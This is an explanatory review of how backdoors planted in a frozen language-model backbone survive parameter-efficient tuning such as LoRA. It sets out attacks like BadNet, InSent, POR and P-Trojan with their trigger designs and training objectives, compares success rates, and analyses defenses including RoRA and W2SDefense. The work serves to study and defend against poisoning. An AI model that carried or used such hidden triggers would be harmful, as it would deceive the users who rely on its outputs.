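# Defenses against inherited backdoors during parameter-efficient tuning of language models

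## How a backdoor passes from a frozen model into a tuned one

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden response that an attacker builds in before other people start using the model. When the input contains a trigger, which may be a rare word, a fixed sentence or an unusual sentence structure, the model gives the output the attacker chose. For example, a spam filter lets a message through, or a sentiment classifier labels a glowing review "negative". *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) lists effectiveness and non-destructiveness among the requirements for a workable backdoor, meaning that the trigger must work reliably and that without it the model must perform about as well as an untampered one. A user who tests a downloaded model on normal data will therefore usually see nothing wrong.

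Most people who build on language models download a pretrained model, called the backbone, from a public hub and adapt it to their own task. Anyone can upload to such a hub. In *LMSanitator*, Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) put the number of models on Hugging Face, the largest hub, at more than 60,000 and judged it impractical to review the security of each one. Adapting a model once meant full fine-tuning, in which training updates every weight. Many users now freeze the backbone and train only a small add-on module, which is called parameter-efficient tuning (PEFT). PEFT needs far less memory, and one stored copy of the backbone can serve many tasks.

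PEFT freezes the backbone, so if the backbone carries a backdoor, the weights that hold it stay unchanged and the trigger tends to keep working in the tuned model. This is called an inherited backdoor. The usual remedies retrain or prune the backbone, which gives up the efficiency that made PEFT attractive, so defenses for this setting mostly act through the add-on, the inputs or the outputs.

### What the user trains

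The backbones are Transformers, which turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between positions, and a feed-forward step then processes each position separately. PEFT methods differ mainly in where they put their trainable parameters.

An adapter is a small network inside a Transformer layer, usually after the attention step, the feed-forward step or both. It compresses each vector to a few dimensions, expands it back to its original size and adds the result to the original vector.

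LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, works alongside the weight matrices. Where the backbone computes $Wx$, the tuned model computes

$$h = Wx + s\,BAx .$$

Here $W$ is the frozen $d \times k$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. LoRA trains only $A$ and $B$, which together hold far fewer numbers than $W$ because the rank $r$ is small. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and a rank of 8, $W$ holds about 1.05 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together hold 16,384, or 1.6% as many.

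The remaining methods train a soft prompt, which steers the model with vectors that training can adjust freely instead of the words of a written prompt such as "Is the following review positive or negative?" Prompt tuning puts these vectors in front of the input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. P-tuning places them among the input embeddings and uses a small encoder network to produce them. Prefix tuning and P-tuning v2 supply trainable vectors to the attention step of every layer. According to Wei and colleagues, P-tuning trains about 0.01% as many parameters per task as full fine-tuning does, and P-tuning v2 trains between 0.1% and 3%.

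A classifier also needs a way to turn the backbone's output into a label. One method uses a small trained layer, called the head, to map the output vector for a summary token at the start of the input to a label. Another has the model fill in a blank in the text, then uses a fixed table to convert the predicted word into a label. The method affects which of the backbone's output vectors an attacker would choose to corrupt.

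The LoRA formula shows why tuning on clean data does so little against a backdoor. Suppose that $W$ helps to produce the attacker's response to a triggered input $x^*$. To cancel that response, the term $s\,BAx^*$ would have to offset part of $Wx^*$. But the user's training data contain no triggers, so the training loss carries no information about $x^*$, and nothing pushes $A$ and $B$ towards the cancellation. Full fine-tuning has the same blind spot. Its advantage is accidental: it rewrites $W$ for the sake of the clean task, and enough rewriting can break the link between trigger and response. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old behaviour as it learns something new. (*Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, a 2026 paper, adds a spectral explanation, which turns on the size and direction of the LoRA update relative to the frozen weights.)

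### Backdoors that target a task and backdoors that target a representation

A task-specific backdoor ties the trigger to one label of a task that the attacker has anticipated. The attacker trains the model on a mixture of clean examples $(x, y)$ and triggered examples $x^*$ with the target label $y_b$, and minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta),\,y) + \mathcal{L}(f(x^*;\theta),\,y_b)\,\big].$$

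The first term keeps the model accurate on clean text and the second teaches it the trigger.

How well a backdoor carries over depends on how much the attacker knows about the user's task. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, distinguish two cases. With full data knowledge, the attacker has the dataset the user will later train on, as might happen when a user outsources training. With full task knowledge, the attacker knows the task but has to poison the model with a similar dataset, such as IMDB film reviews in place of SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The second case is closer to a stranger uploading a model to a hub.

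A task-agnostic backdoor needs no such guess. The attacker picks a vector in advance, the predefined vector or PV, and trains the backbone to output it whenever the trigger is present. Wei and colleagues write the attacker's objective in two parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_e\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_e(f(x^*;\theta),\,\mathrm{PV})\big] + \lambda_u\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_u(f(x;\theta))\big].$$

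The effectiveness loss $\mathcal{L}_e$ measures the distance between the output for a triggered input and the PV. The utility loss $\mathcal{L}_u$ keeps the output for clean text useful, and the two weights $\lambda$ set the balance between the losses. When a user later trains a head on top, the head divides the space of output vectors into regions, one for each label, and the PV falls into one of them. Every input with that trigger produces an output close to the PV, so it receives that region's label, whatever the rest of the text says.

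The attacker cannot know beforehand which label that will be, so they usually install several triggers with PVs at right angles to one another. The original attacks used six or eight, so that at least one would probably produce a useful label. Once the victim's service is running, the attacker queries it to find out which triggers do. The attack takes little computing. Wei and colleagues poisoned the smaller version of RoBERTa, a widely used language model, in under 25 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, and the larger version in under 70.

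Eight attacks recur in tests of the defenses. The first three in this list are task-specific, at least as the defense papers use them, and the other five are task-agnostic.

- BadNet inserts a rare word, such as "mn", as the trigger.
- InSent inserts a fixed sentence, for example "I watched this 3D movie".
- SynAttack rewrites the input so that its grammatical structure serves as the trigger, with no telltale word to find.
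- POR pulls the summary token's output towards a PV, and keeps clean outputs close to those of an untouched reference copy.
- NeuBA does the same for triggered text, but preserves clean behaviour by continuing to train the model to fill in blanks.
- BToP attacks the output at the blank, which suits models that answer by filling one in.
- BadPre, by Chen and colleagues (2021), sets no PV; it trains the backbone to predict wrong words for the blanks in triggered text, which spoils the representation in general.
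- UOR, by Du and colleagues (2023), learns the output representations for its triggers through contrastive training instead of fixing them by hand.

### How to count a success

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly. A defense that lowers it noticeably has a cost even when no attack ever comes. The attack success rate (ASR) is harder to pin down. For a task-specific backdoor, the survey by Zhao and colleagues defines it as

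$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered test inputs that receive the target label}}{\text{all triggered test inputs}} .$$

A task-agnostic backdoor has no target label, so researchers count the triggered inputs that the model misclassifies. When there are several triggers, they can report the average ASR, which is the mean of the rates for the individual triggers, or the maximum ASR, which is the rate for the most effective trigger. Wei and colleagues use a stricter count, trying all six triggers on each input and recording a success if any of them causes a misclassification.

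These choices can change a result greatly. For example, a backbone used for a balanced two-label task might have two triggers, one that sends every input to "positive" and one that sends every input to "negative". If ASR is measured on all inputs that the model would otherwise classify correctly, each trigger flips about half of them, so the average and maximum ASR are both about 50%, while the any-trigger count gives 100%. Other papers test each trigger only on inputs that do not already have the label it produces, and would report 100% for both the average and the maximum. Results from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same definitions.

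Defenses also differ in what they do with an input they have caught. Some reject it, so the user gets no answer and the attack does not count as a success. Others try to return the right label despite the trigger. Wei and colleagues contrast their own method, which deletes the trigger words it finds and classifies the remaining text, with two earlier ones, STRIP and RAP, which discard the input. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) leaves a filtering defense out of its comparison because inputs that the filter removes never reach the classifier. Both kinds of defense can achieve an ASR near zero. Rejection may be good enough for a spam filter, but it is less suitable when a customer's legitimate complaint happens to contain the trigger.

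### How much survives

Zhao and colleagues made the most extensive comparison of full and parameter-efficient tuning. They poisoned several backbones with 800 to 1,500 examples each, until every attack worked more than 95% of the time, and then tuned the models on clean data. The attacks were clean-label, meaning that the poisoned examples keep their true labels and so look normal to a reader. The table gives the ASR in percent on SST-2 when the attacker had only IMDB reviews. BERT and RoBERTa are the large versions of encoder models built to analyse text, and LLaMA is a generative model with 7 billion parameters.

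| Backbone and attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning | P-tuning | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, BadNet | 77.63 | 99.70 | 98.78 | 99.30 | 98.31 |
| BERT, InSent | 68.24 | 100 | 99.78 | 99.26 | 95.85 |
| BERT, SynAttack | 67.88 | 79.32 | 91.32 | 88.03 | 80.78 |
| RoBERTa, BadNet | 13.75 | 99.74 | 100 | 99.96 | 43.78 |
| RoBERTa, InSent | 9.35 | 87.09 | 97.76 | 98.64 | 66.30 |
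| RoBERTa, SynAttack | 58.45 | 71.10 | 80.60 | 72.71 | 66.41 |
| LLaMA, BadNet | 33.66 | 100 | 100 | 100 | not run |
| LLaMA, InSent | 14.19 | 100 | 100 | 100 | not run |
| LLaMA, SynAttack | 47.19 | 70.85 | 95.05 | 87.02 | not run |

In every row, the backdoor survives PEFT better than it survives full fine-tuning. The gap ranges from about 8 percentage points (RoBERTa, SynAttack, P-tuning v2) to almost 90. SynAttack weakens more under LoRA than the other two attacks do. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its trigger structure may also occur naturally in the clean training data. This would fit the account above, because the add-on can learn from a trigger that appears in training with correct labels.

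In the right-hand columns, a larger add-on seems able to weaken a backdoor, but not reliably. On RoBERTa, the ASR averages 90.43% after P-tuning and 58.83% after P-tuning v2, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of parameters that P-tuning v2 trains. On BERT, however, the two methods differ much less.

Full fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors either, and its results vary widely in the same paper's other experiments. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, full fine-tuning left the ASR of BadNet and InSent at 98% or higher on all three backbones. On Vicuna, a chat model derived from LLaMA, it left BadNet at 98.57% on SST-2. The attacker's data also matter, since the 14.19% for InSent on LLaMA rises to 99.67% when the attacker has poisoned the model with SST-2 itself. Zhao and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning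 forgets less of the backdoor when the data do not shift between poisoning and tuning, yet for BadNet on BERT the ASR falls from 77.63% to 45.80%. With SynAttack on BERT and CoLA, LoRA even leaves a lower ASR than full fine-tuning, 16.45% compared with 23.99%.

So the size of the gap depends heavily on the setting. The paper's most consistent result is that a simple rare-word trigger persists under LoRA. With BadNet, the attack success rate stayed above 92% after LoRA tuning in every combination of backbone, dataset and attacker knowledge that the paper covers.

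Task-agnostic backdoors also persist, though their success varies more. Wei and colleagues tuned four backbones, BERT and RoBERTa in two sizes each, on six classification tasks. With P-tuning, the ASR exceeded 99% in 20 of 24 runs, and the four exceptions, all on a dataset of company emails, ranged from 76% to 92%. With P-tuning v2, it exceeded 99% in 19 of 48 runs, and some attacks failed outright, such as NeuBA on the larger BERT, which had an ASR of 11.11% on a logical entailment task. This comparison mixes the effect of the tuning method with that of the attack, because the P-tuning runs all used BToP and the P-tuning v2 runs all used NeuBA or POR. The attacks differed because they corrupt different output tokens. Zhao and colleagues' RoBERTa runs, which hold the attack fixed, are better evidence for Wei and colleagues' conclusion that P-tuning is the more vulnerable method.

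Wei and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, using the POR attack on the smaller RoBERTa backbone and a news classification task. As the training set grew, the ASR fell gradually under full fine-tuning but stayed high under prompt tuning. After training on 6,000 examples, the prompt-tuned model's outputs for triggered text were still close to the PV, while the fully tuned model's outputs had moved far from it. PEFT users therefore cannot count on more clean data to remove the backdoor.

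Most of this evidence comes from older classifiers. Newer generative models have been studied less, and the results are less consistent. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, trained small Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3.2 models to refuse prompts containing a trigger, then tuned them on clean SST-2 data. The success rate of a plain BadNet trigger fell from 87% to 4% on the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA3.2 model and from 46% to 0% on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the trigger still worked 70% of the time.

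The same paper introduces P-Trojan, an attack designed to resist forgetting. It searches for trigger tokens whose training gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the clean task, so that each step of clean training tends to reinforce the backdoor. These triggers kept an ASR of 100% after clean tuning on all three models. Further training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming, without SST-2 data, reduced the ASR to 67% when all weights were updated but left it at 100% when part of the model was frozen. None of these experiments used LoRA, so they are only indirect evidence about PEFT, but the result for partial freezing is consistent with the classifier studies.

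Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *BadReasoner*, tested LoRA on models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Their backdoor wastes computing time by making the model reason at greater length with each repetition of a trigger word such as "TODO", while the answer stays correct. On school mathematics problems, a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 series wrote 135 tokens on average without the trigger, 315 with one trigger and 458 with two. Yi and colleagues then tuned the poisoned model again with LoRA on 100 clean examples, and its reasoning still grew markedly longer as they added triggers. However, 100 examples is a small amount of clean data, and the backdoor had itself entered the model through LoRA training, so the case is not quite the same as a backbone poisoned in all its weights. The test also measured reasoning length, which cannot be converted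 into an ASR.

Attack results from older models may not carry over to new ones. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran representative attacks under a common protocol and found that success depended strongly on the model and did not rise steadily with its size. Attacks that edit a model's weights directly and had worked on earlier models lost much of their effect on recent open ones. These results concern how easily an attacker can install a backdoor, so they give no reassurance about one that an attacker has already installed and tested before release.

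### What the defender has and lacks

The attacker in all these studies acts before the release. They control the backbone's weights and can choose the triggers, the target label or the PVs. After the release, they can send inputs to the finished system but cannot control how the user trains the add-on, which users do themselves on clean data. Ready-made add-ons from strangers are a separate risk because an attacker can poison those too, as *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) demonstrates.

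The defender is normally the same person as the user. They have labelled clean data for their own task and can easily collect unlabelled text; Wei and colleagues use only 2,000 ordinary sentences. They also have the backbone's weights on their own machine, so they can inspect its internal vectors, compute gradients through it and run it as often as they like, even if they prefer not to change it.

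The defender does not know the trigger, the target label or the PV, and has no examples of poisoned inputs. The defender also has no clean copy of the backbone to compare with the suspect one, which rules out some otherwise effective methods. Fine-mixing, for example, blends the weights of the poisoned model with those of a clean one before further tuning, but a user who had the clean model could tune that instead. The defender usually does not know whether the backbone has a backdoor. Most downloaded models presumably have none, so a defense for routine use must leave clean models about as accurate as they were before.

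## Training a LoRA update to outweigh the backdoor

Clean training data will rarely teach a LoRA update to cancel the backdoor, but the update could still push the model so strongly towards the correct label that the trigger no longer determines the answer. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen calculate how strong that push would have to be. They conclude that LoRA usually fails because its updates are too small and point in unhelpful directions, whereas the common explanation had been their low rank. Their method, RoRA, changes how LoRA trains its update. Another method, W2SDefense, keeps ordinary LoRA but uses a small clean model to guide it.

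### Cancelling the backdoor or outweighing it

Luong and Chen treat the poisoned weights as the sum of a part that does the clean task and a part that carries the backdoor. After tuning, the model computes with

$$W' = W_{\text{clean}} + W_{\text{pois}} + s\,\Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA .$$

A defender can't identify the first two parts from a downloaded model, but the split helps distinguish two strategies. Suppose the trigger "mn" in a glowing film review gives "negative" a 10-point lead over "positive". Direct cancellation would remove those 10 points, which requires the defender to know which directions in the weights respond to "mn". Task dominance leaves them in place and adds more than 10 points to "positive" based on the review's other words. Luong and Chen pursue only this second strategy, which doesn't require knowing the trigger.

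To compare the strength of the update with that of the backbone, they use singular values. Any matrix can be written as a sum

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where the $v_i$ are input directions at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions $u_i$. Each term takes the part of the input that lies along $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i \ge 0$ and sends the result out along $u_i$. The largest singular value is called the spectral norm. It is the most by which the matrix can stretch any input.

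The rank of a LoRA update limits how many of its singular values can be nonzero, but not how large they can be. Even a rank-one update could therefore, in principle, outweigh the whole backbone in one direction.

### How strong the update must be

The calculation uses a deliberately simple model, a single frozen linear classifier $W_{\text{pre}}$ with an update $\Delta W$ added to it. Let $x$ be a clean input with correct label $y$, let $x^*$ be the same input with the trigger, and let $y_b$ be the attacker's label. Both inputs are scaled to length 1. The classifier gives each label a score, and the margin is the score of $y$ minus the score of $y_b$:

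$$M_s(x^*) = c^{\top}(W_{\text{pre}} + s\,\Delta W)\,x^* .$$

The vector $c$ has a 1 in the position of $y$, a −1 in the position of $y_b$ and zeros elsewhere. The attack fails to produce its label if this margin is positive.

Write $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ for the spectral norms of $W_{\text{pre}}$ and $\Delta W$. A matrix with spectral norm $\sigma$ can move the margin of an input of length 1 by at most $\lVert c\rVert\sigma$, where $\lVert c\rVert$ is the length of $c$. Three numbers express the relevant effects as fractions of that maximum:

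- $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ measures how strongly the backbone favours the attacker's label on the triggered input, so that $c^{\top}W_{\text{pre}}x^* = -\rho_{\text{bd}}\lVert c\rVert\sigma_{\text{pre}}$.
- $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ measures how strongly the update favours the correct label on the clean input, so that $c^{\top}\Delta W x \ge \rho_{\text{cl}}\lVert c\rVert\sigma_\Delta$.
- $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ limits how much the trigger can change the update's contribution, so that $|c^{\top}\Delta W(x^*-x)| \le \rho_{\text{tr}}\lVert c\rVert\sigma_\Delta$.

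On the triggered input, the update contributes its effect on the clean input plus whatever the trigger changes. This comes to at least $(\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}})\lVert c\rVert\sigma_\Delta$, so

$$M_s(x^*) \ge \lVert c\rVert\big(-\rho_{\text{bd}}\,\sigma_{\text{pre}} + s\,(\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}})\,\sigma_\Delta\big).$$

If $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ exceeds $\rho_{\text{tr}}$, the right-hand side is positive for every scale $s$ above the threshold

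$$s^{\star} = \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_\Delta}.$$

The proof in the paper's appendix has a gap at this point. The definition of $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ above is an equality, but Luong and Chen assume only that $c^{\top}W_{\text{pre}}x^* \le -\rho_{\text{bd}}\lVert c\rVert\sigma_{\text{pre}}$, which sets a minimum strength for the backdoor. A guarantee needs a maximum, and the proof uses the inequality as if it were reversed. The gap is easy to fix, either by letting $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ be the exact value, as here, or by replacing it with 1, its largest possible value, which gives a higher threshold that is safe for any backdoor. Both fixes preserve the general relationship.

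As an example with invented numbers, take $\rho_{\text{bd}}=0.6$, $\rho_{\text{cl}}=0.5$, $\rho_{\text{tr}}=0.2$, $\sigma_{\text{pre}}=20$ and $\sigma_\Delta=1$. The threshold is then $(0.6/0.3)\times 20 = 40$, or about 67 in the version that is safe for any backdoor. A common LoRA scale is 2, which is one twentieth of the first threshold. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change (illustrative) | $s^{\star}$ |
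|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Weaker backdoor, $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ from 0.6 to 0.3 | 20 |
| Smaller backbone weights, $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ from 20 to 10 | 20 |
| Larger update, $\sigma_\Delta$ from 1 to 4 | 10 |
| Update more useful on clean text, $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ from 0.5 to 0.8 | 20 |
| Update unaffected by the trigger, $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ from 0.2 to 0 | 24 |

With a frozen backbone, the defender can act only on the last three rows. They also cannot calculate $s^{\star}$, because $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ and $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ depend on a trigger they have never seen.

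A single linear classifier leaves out much of what happens in a real backbone, which has many layers with nonlinear steps between them. An update in one layer changes the input to every later layer, and a trigger can work by redirecting attention, which the linear model does not represent. The linear model also depends on $x^*$ still carrying information about the correct label. A task-agnostic backdoor may violate this condition, because no scaling of a final classifier could sort texts whose outputs all lie close to one predefined vector.

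Even within the linear model, the result ensures only that the correct label scores higher than the attacker's label, $y_b$. In a task with three or more labels, a third label could still score highest. The result also does not cover inputs whose correct label is $y_b$, which are the ones a greatly enlarged update might start to misclassify.

### Are LoRA updates really too weak?

Luong and Chen measured spectral norms in tuned BERT and RoBERTa models and found that the update's norm was far smaller than that of the frozen weights in every layer. They also scaled up a finished LoRA update on a LLaMA model with a BadNet backdoor. The attack success rate stayed close to its maximum at small and moderate scales and then dropped sharply, which is consistent with a threshold. However, clean accuracy also fell at a scale of 128, so increasing the update's size is a crude remedy on its own.

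Luong and Chen have less direct evidence about the update's direction. Its leading direction had a low but nonzero similarity to the 32 leading directions of the frozen weights. They worry that some of those 32 directions respond to the trigger, in which case a larger update would amplify the trigger too. This remains a conjecture because they did not identify the trigger's directions.

They also suggest that LoRA learns little about the clean task because the poisoned model already does it well. For example, a BERT model poisoned using film reviews (MR) scored 86% on customer reviews (CR) before any tuning. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the poisoned LLaMA model scored only 51% on SST-2 before tuning, about as good as guessing, and LoRA raised that to 96%. The update must have supplied most of what the model needed for the task, yet the backdoor still worked every time.

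Research on ordinary forgetting supports the emphasis on size but complicates the claim that LoRA is weak. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA adds "intruder dimensions" to the weights, which are directions with large singular values that barely resemble any direction in the original matrix. Shrinking them restored much of the model's lost language modelling ability with little harm to the new task. Full fine-tuning usually caused more forgetting than LoRA, but some choices of LoRA scale and learning rate reversed the order. An intruder can rank among a matrix's ten strongest directions and still be much weaker than the strongest one, so these measurements may be compatible with those behind the claim that LoRA is weak. The results suggest, however, that LoRA's weakness depends on its training settings.

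Low rank is plausibly not the main cause, but this is not settled. Rank does not appear in $s^{\star}$, but a linear classifier with two labels could hardly show its importance, because one well-chosen direction is enough to change the margin. The W2SDefense tests provide better evidence because they used rank 512 instead of the usual 8 or 16. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that gives the update a quarter as many numbers as the matrix itself, and plain LoRA still left the BadNet attack on LLaMA3 with a success rate of 99.78%. However, the LoRA scale is normally a constant divided by the rank, so raising the rank while holding the constant fixed also shrinks the scale.

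A weak update can be an advantage when the poison is in the user's own training data. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, found that LoRA resisted such backdoors better than full fine-tuning did. LoRA changes the model less, which preserves an inherited backdoor but also makes a new one harder to install.

### The three parts of RoRA

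RoRA tries to raise $\rho_{\text{cl}}$, lower $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ and increase the update's strength, with one change for each.

The first change applies dropout to the frozen weights. At each training step, RoRA sets a random share $p$ of them to zero for that step only:

$$W = \text{Dropout}_p(W_{\text{pre}}) + s\,\Delta W .$$

The usual share is 10%. Because the backbone is slightly damaged, the update has to learn more of the clean task itself, which should raise $\rho_{\text{cl}}$. The full frozen weights are restored when training ends.

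The second change adds a penalty to the training loss. Let the columns of $U$ and $V$ hold the output and input directions of $W_{\text{pre}}$. The penalty is

$$\Omega(A,B) = \lVert U^{\top}B\rVert_F^2 + \lVert AV\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. It grows as the update's own directions overlap with those of the backbone. Luong and Chen multiply it by a weight $\lambda$, usually 10, and add it to the ordinary loss. The hope is that an update at right angles to the backbone's directions will also be at right angles to whichever of them carry the trigger.

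The formula as printed does not quite do this. If $U$ and $V$ contain all the directions of a square matrix, then $\lVert U^{\top}B\rVert_F$ equals $\lVert B\rVert_F$ and $\lVert AV\rVert_F$ equals $\lVert A\rVert_F$. The penalty would then be ordinary weight decay, which shrinks the update without favoring any direction. It can have the intended effect only if $U$ and $V$ are limited to the backbone's leading directions, and the paper does not say how many to keep.

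The third change comes after training. RoRA enlarges the update until its spectral norm matches that of the frozen matrix in the same layer:

$$s = \frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_\Delta}.$$

In practice, Luong and Chen do this only in the top three layers, which influence the final label most. (A defense called Obliviate instead enlarges the add-on during training, through an extra loss term.) In the invented example, this rule gives a scale of 20, half of the required 40. That would be enough only if the other two changes raised $\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}}$ from 0.3 to above $\rho_{\text{bd}}$, which is 0.6. Against the strongest possible backdoor, the rule's scale never exceeds the guaranteed threshold, because $\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}}$ cannot be greater than 1. The theory therefore motivates RoRA but does not prove that it works, and the evidence for it comes from experiments.

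### What RoRA achieved

Luong and Chen tested RoRA on BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA. They poisoned each backbone much as Zhao, Gan and colleagues did, using a dataset similar to the user's. The table gives the ASR as a percentage on the poisoned test set after tuning on clean data.

| Backbone and attack | SST-2, LoRA | SST-2, RoRA | CR, LoRA | CR, RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, BadNet | 99.70 | 7.48 | 92.58 | 2.70 |
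| BERT, InSent | 100 | 10.45 | 84.20 | 1.46 |
| RoBERTa, BadNet | 99.74 | 6.49 | 99.93 | 7.28 |
| RoBERTa, InSent | 87.09 | 17.05 | 98.82 | 4.78 |
| LLaMA, BadNet | 100 | 2.31 | 100 | 4.37 |
| LLaMA, InSent | 100 | 11.88 | 100 | 10.19 |

These large reductions came with little loss of accuracy. On these two datasets, clean accuracy was at most 2.2 percentage points below that of plain LoRA, and in half of the cases it was slightly higher. RoRA also had a lower ASR than full fine-tuning in every row except RoBERTa with InSent on SST-2. Each training step took 6% to 17% longer.

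The results were worse on CoLA, the grammar task, for which the attacker had used film reviews as poisoned data. RoRA reduced the ASR of BadNet, which uses a rare word as its trigger, to about 5% on BERT and RoBERTa but only to 30.24% on LLaMA. With InSent, which uses a whole sentence, 60.06% of attacks still succeeded on BERT and 74.90% on RoBERTa.

RoRA's figures may also somewhat overstate its performance. Luong and Chen report the best of several runs for RoRA but took the LoRA and full fine-tuning figures from the earlier comparison by Zhao, Gan and colleagues. A user gets one model and, with no triggered inputs to test it on, cannot tell whether it came from a good run.

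An ablation, in which the researchers switch parts of a method on and off, indicates which changes matter. These are the ASRs on SST-2.

| Backbone and attack | Plain LoRA | Dropout only | Penalty only | All three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, BadNet | 99.74 | 10.34 | 13.42 | 6.49 |
| RoBERTa, InSent | 87.09 | 65.68 | 93.84 | 17.05 |
| LLaMA, BadNet | 100 | 22.99 | 77.45 | 2.31 |
| LLaMA, InSent | 100 | 12.76 | 98.35 | 11.88 |

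Dropout accounts for much of the reduction in ASR. The penalty alone helps a great deal in only one case, and it raises the ASR with InSent on RoBERTa. Luong and Chen see the parts as complementary. The RoBERTa InSent result supports this, since neither dropout nor the penalty alone comes close to the full method there. But they did not test dropout with rescaling and no penalty. That combination might work nearly as well as the full method, and if it did, the half of the theory about avoiding the backbone's directions would have little support.

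The defense is sensitive to the dropout share. At 5% instead of 10%, the ASR on LLaMA with BadNet was 54.13%. At 30%, the ASR also rose sharply, and clean accuracy on LLaMA fell to 88.63%. A user who measured clean accuracy could detect that 30% was too high, but probably not that 5% was too low. The penalty weight mattered less. Values from 1 to 20 kept the ASR below 3.2% on LLaMA and at or below 16.5% on RoBERTa. Making the update large from the start of training is no substitute for rescaling it afterwards. When Luong and Chen raised the training scale on RoBERTa from 2 to 16, the ASR rose to 69.2%.

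They also combined RoRA with three variants of LoRA and concluded that it works with any of them. On RoBERTa the ASR fell substantially in every test, but on LLaMA the results were mixed. With DoRA, which trains the size and direction of the weights separately, the InSent attack still succeeded 75.14% of the time on SST-2 and 89.19% on CR. With PiSSA, the ASR on CR fell only from 98.75% to 94.39%. PiSSA starts its update from the strongest directions of the pretrained matrix, while RoRA's penalty pushes the update away from the backbone's directions, so the two may conflict.

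Even where RoRA succeeds, the backdoor is still in the frozen weights. The trigger will probably work again if a user detaches the add-on or later trains an ordinary one for another task on the same backbone. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) shows that a low ASR can be misleading in the reverse situation, where the backbone is clean and a downloaded LoRA adapter carries the backdoor. Removing one suspect direction from each of the adapter's matrices cut the ASR from 60.4% to zero, but a single pass of training on five poisoned examples raised it above 90%. This is a harsh test, because a clean model also learned the backdoor from the same five examples by the second pass. Luong and Chen did not test whether RoRA's protection survives further training.

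### Guidance from a small clean model

RoRA strengthens the update using only the user's labels, while W2SDefense adds a small teacher model as a second source of information. In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) observe that a user who lacks the resources to fully tune a model with 7 billion parameters can easily do so with one of 110 million. They then use a form of knowledge distillation, which means training one model to imitate another, with the small model as the teacher and the large poisoned model as the student.

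The user first downloads a clean copy of BERT or GPT-2 from its official source and fully tunes it on their clean data. An extra linear layer converts its output vectors to the length that the large model uses. The user then freezes the poisoned backbone and trains a LoRA update on the same data with a loss of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} .$$

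The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the correct label. The second penalises differences between the student's and the teacher's label probabilities, after a temperature setting has smoothed both. The third, feature alignment, is the average squared distance between their final hidden vectors.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 and the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and Qwen2.5, using BERT as the teacher. AG News contains news articles in four categories. Each cell gives the ASR for the target label in percent, first with plain LoRA and then with W2SDefense.

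| Dataset and attack | LLaMA3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BadNet | 99.78 → 2.20 | 99.78 → 6.27 | 92.85 → 7.04 |
| SST-2, InSent | 99.89 → 9.79 | 90.21 → 10.01 | 83.06 → 10.89 |
| SST-2, SynAttack | 17.27 → 15.62 | 17.38 → 14.41 | 24.64 → 17.05 |
| CR, BadNet | 100 → 6.24 | 100 → 8.32 | 86.07 → 2.91 |
| CR, InSent | 99.79 → 17.88 | 82.33 → 10.60 | 100 → 4.99 |
| AG News, BadNet | 83.60 → 7.07 | 98.00 → 9.33 | 98.53 → 6.80 |
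| AG News, InSent | 90.67 → 8.67 | 91.60 → 32.80 | 99.47 → 8.40 |
| AG News, SynAttack | 94.80 → 37.60 | 95.20 → 46.80 | 77.60 → 16.40 |

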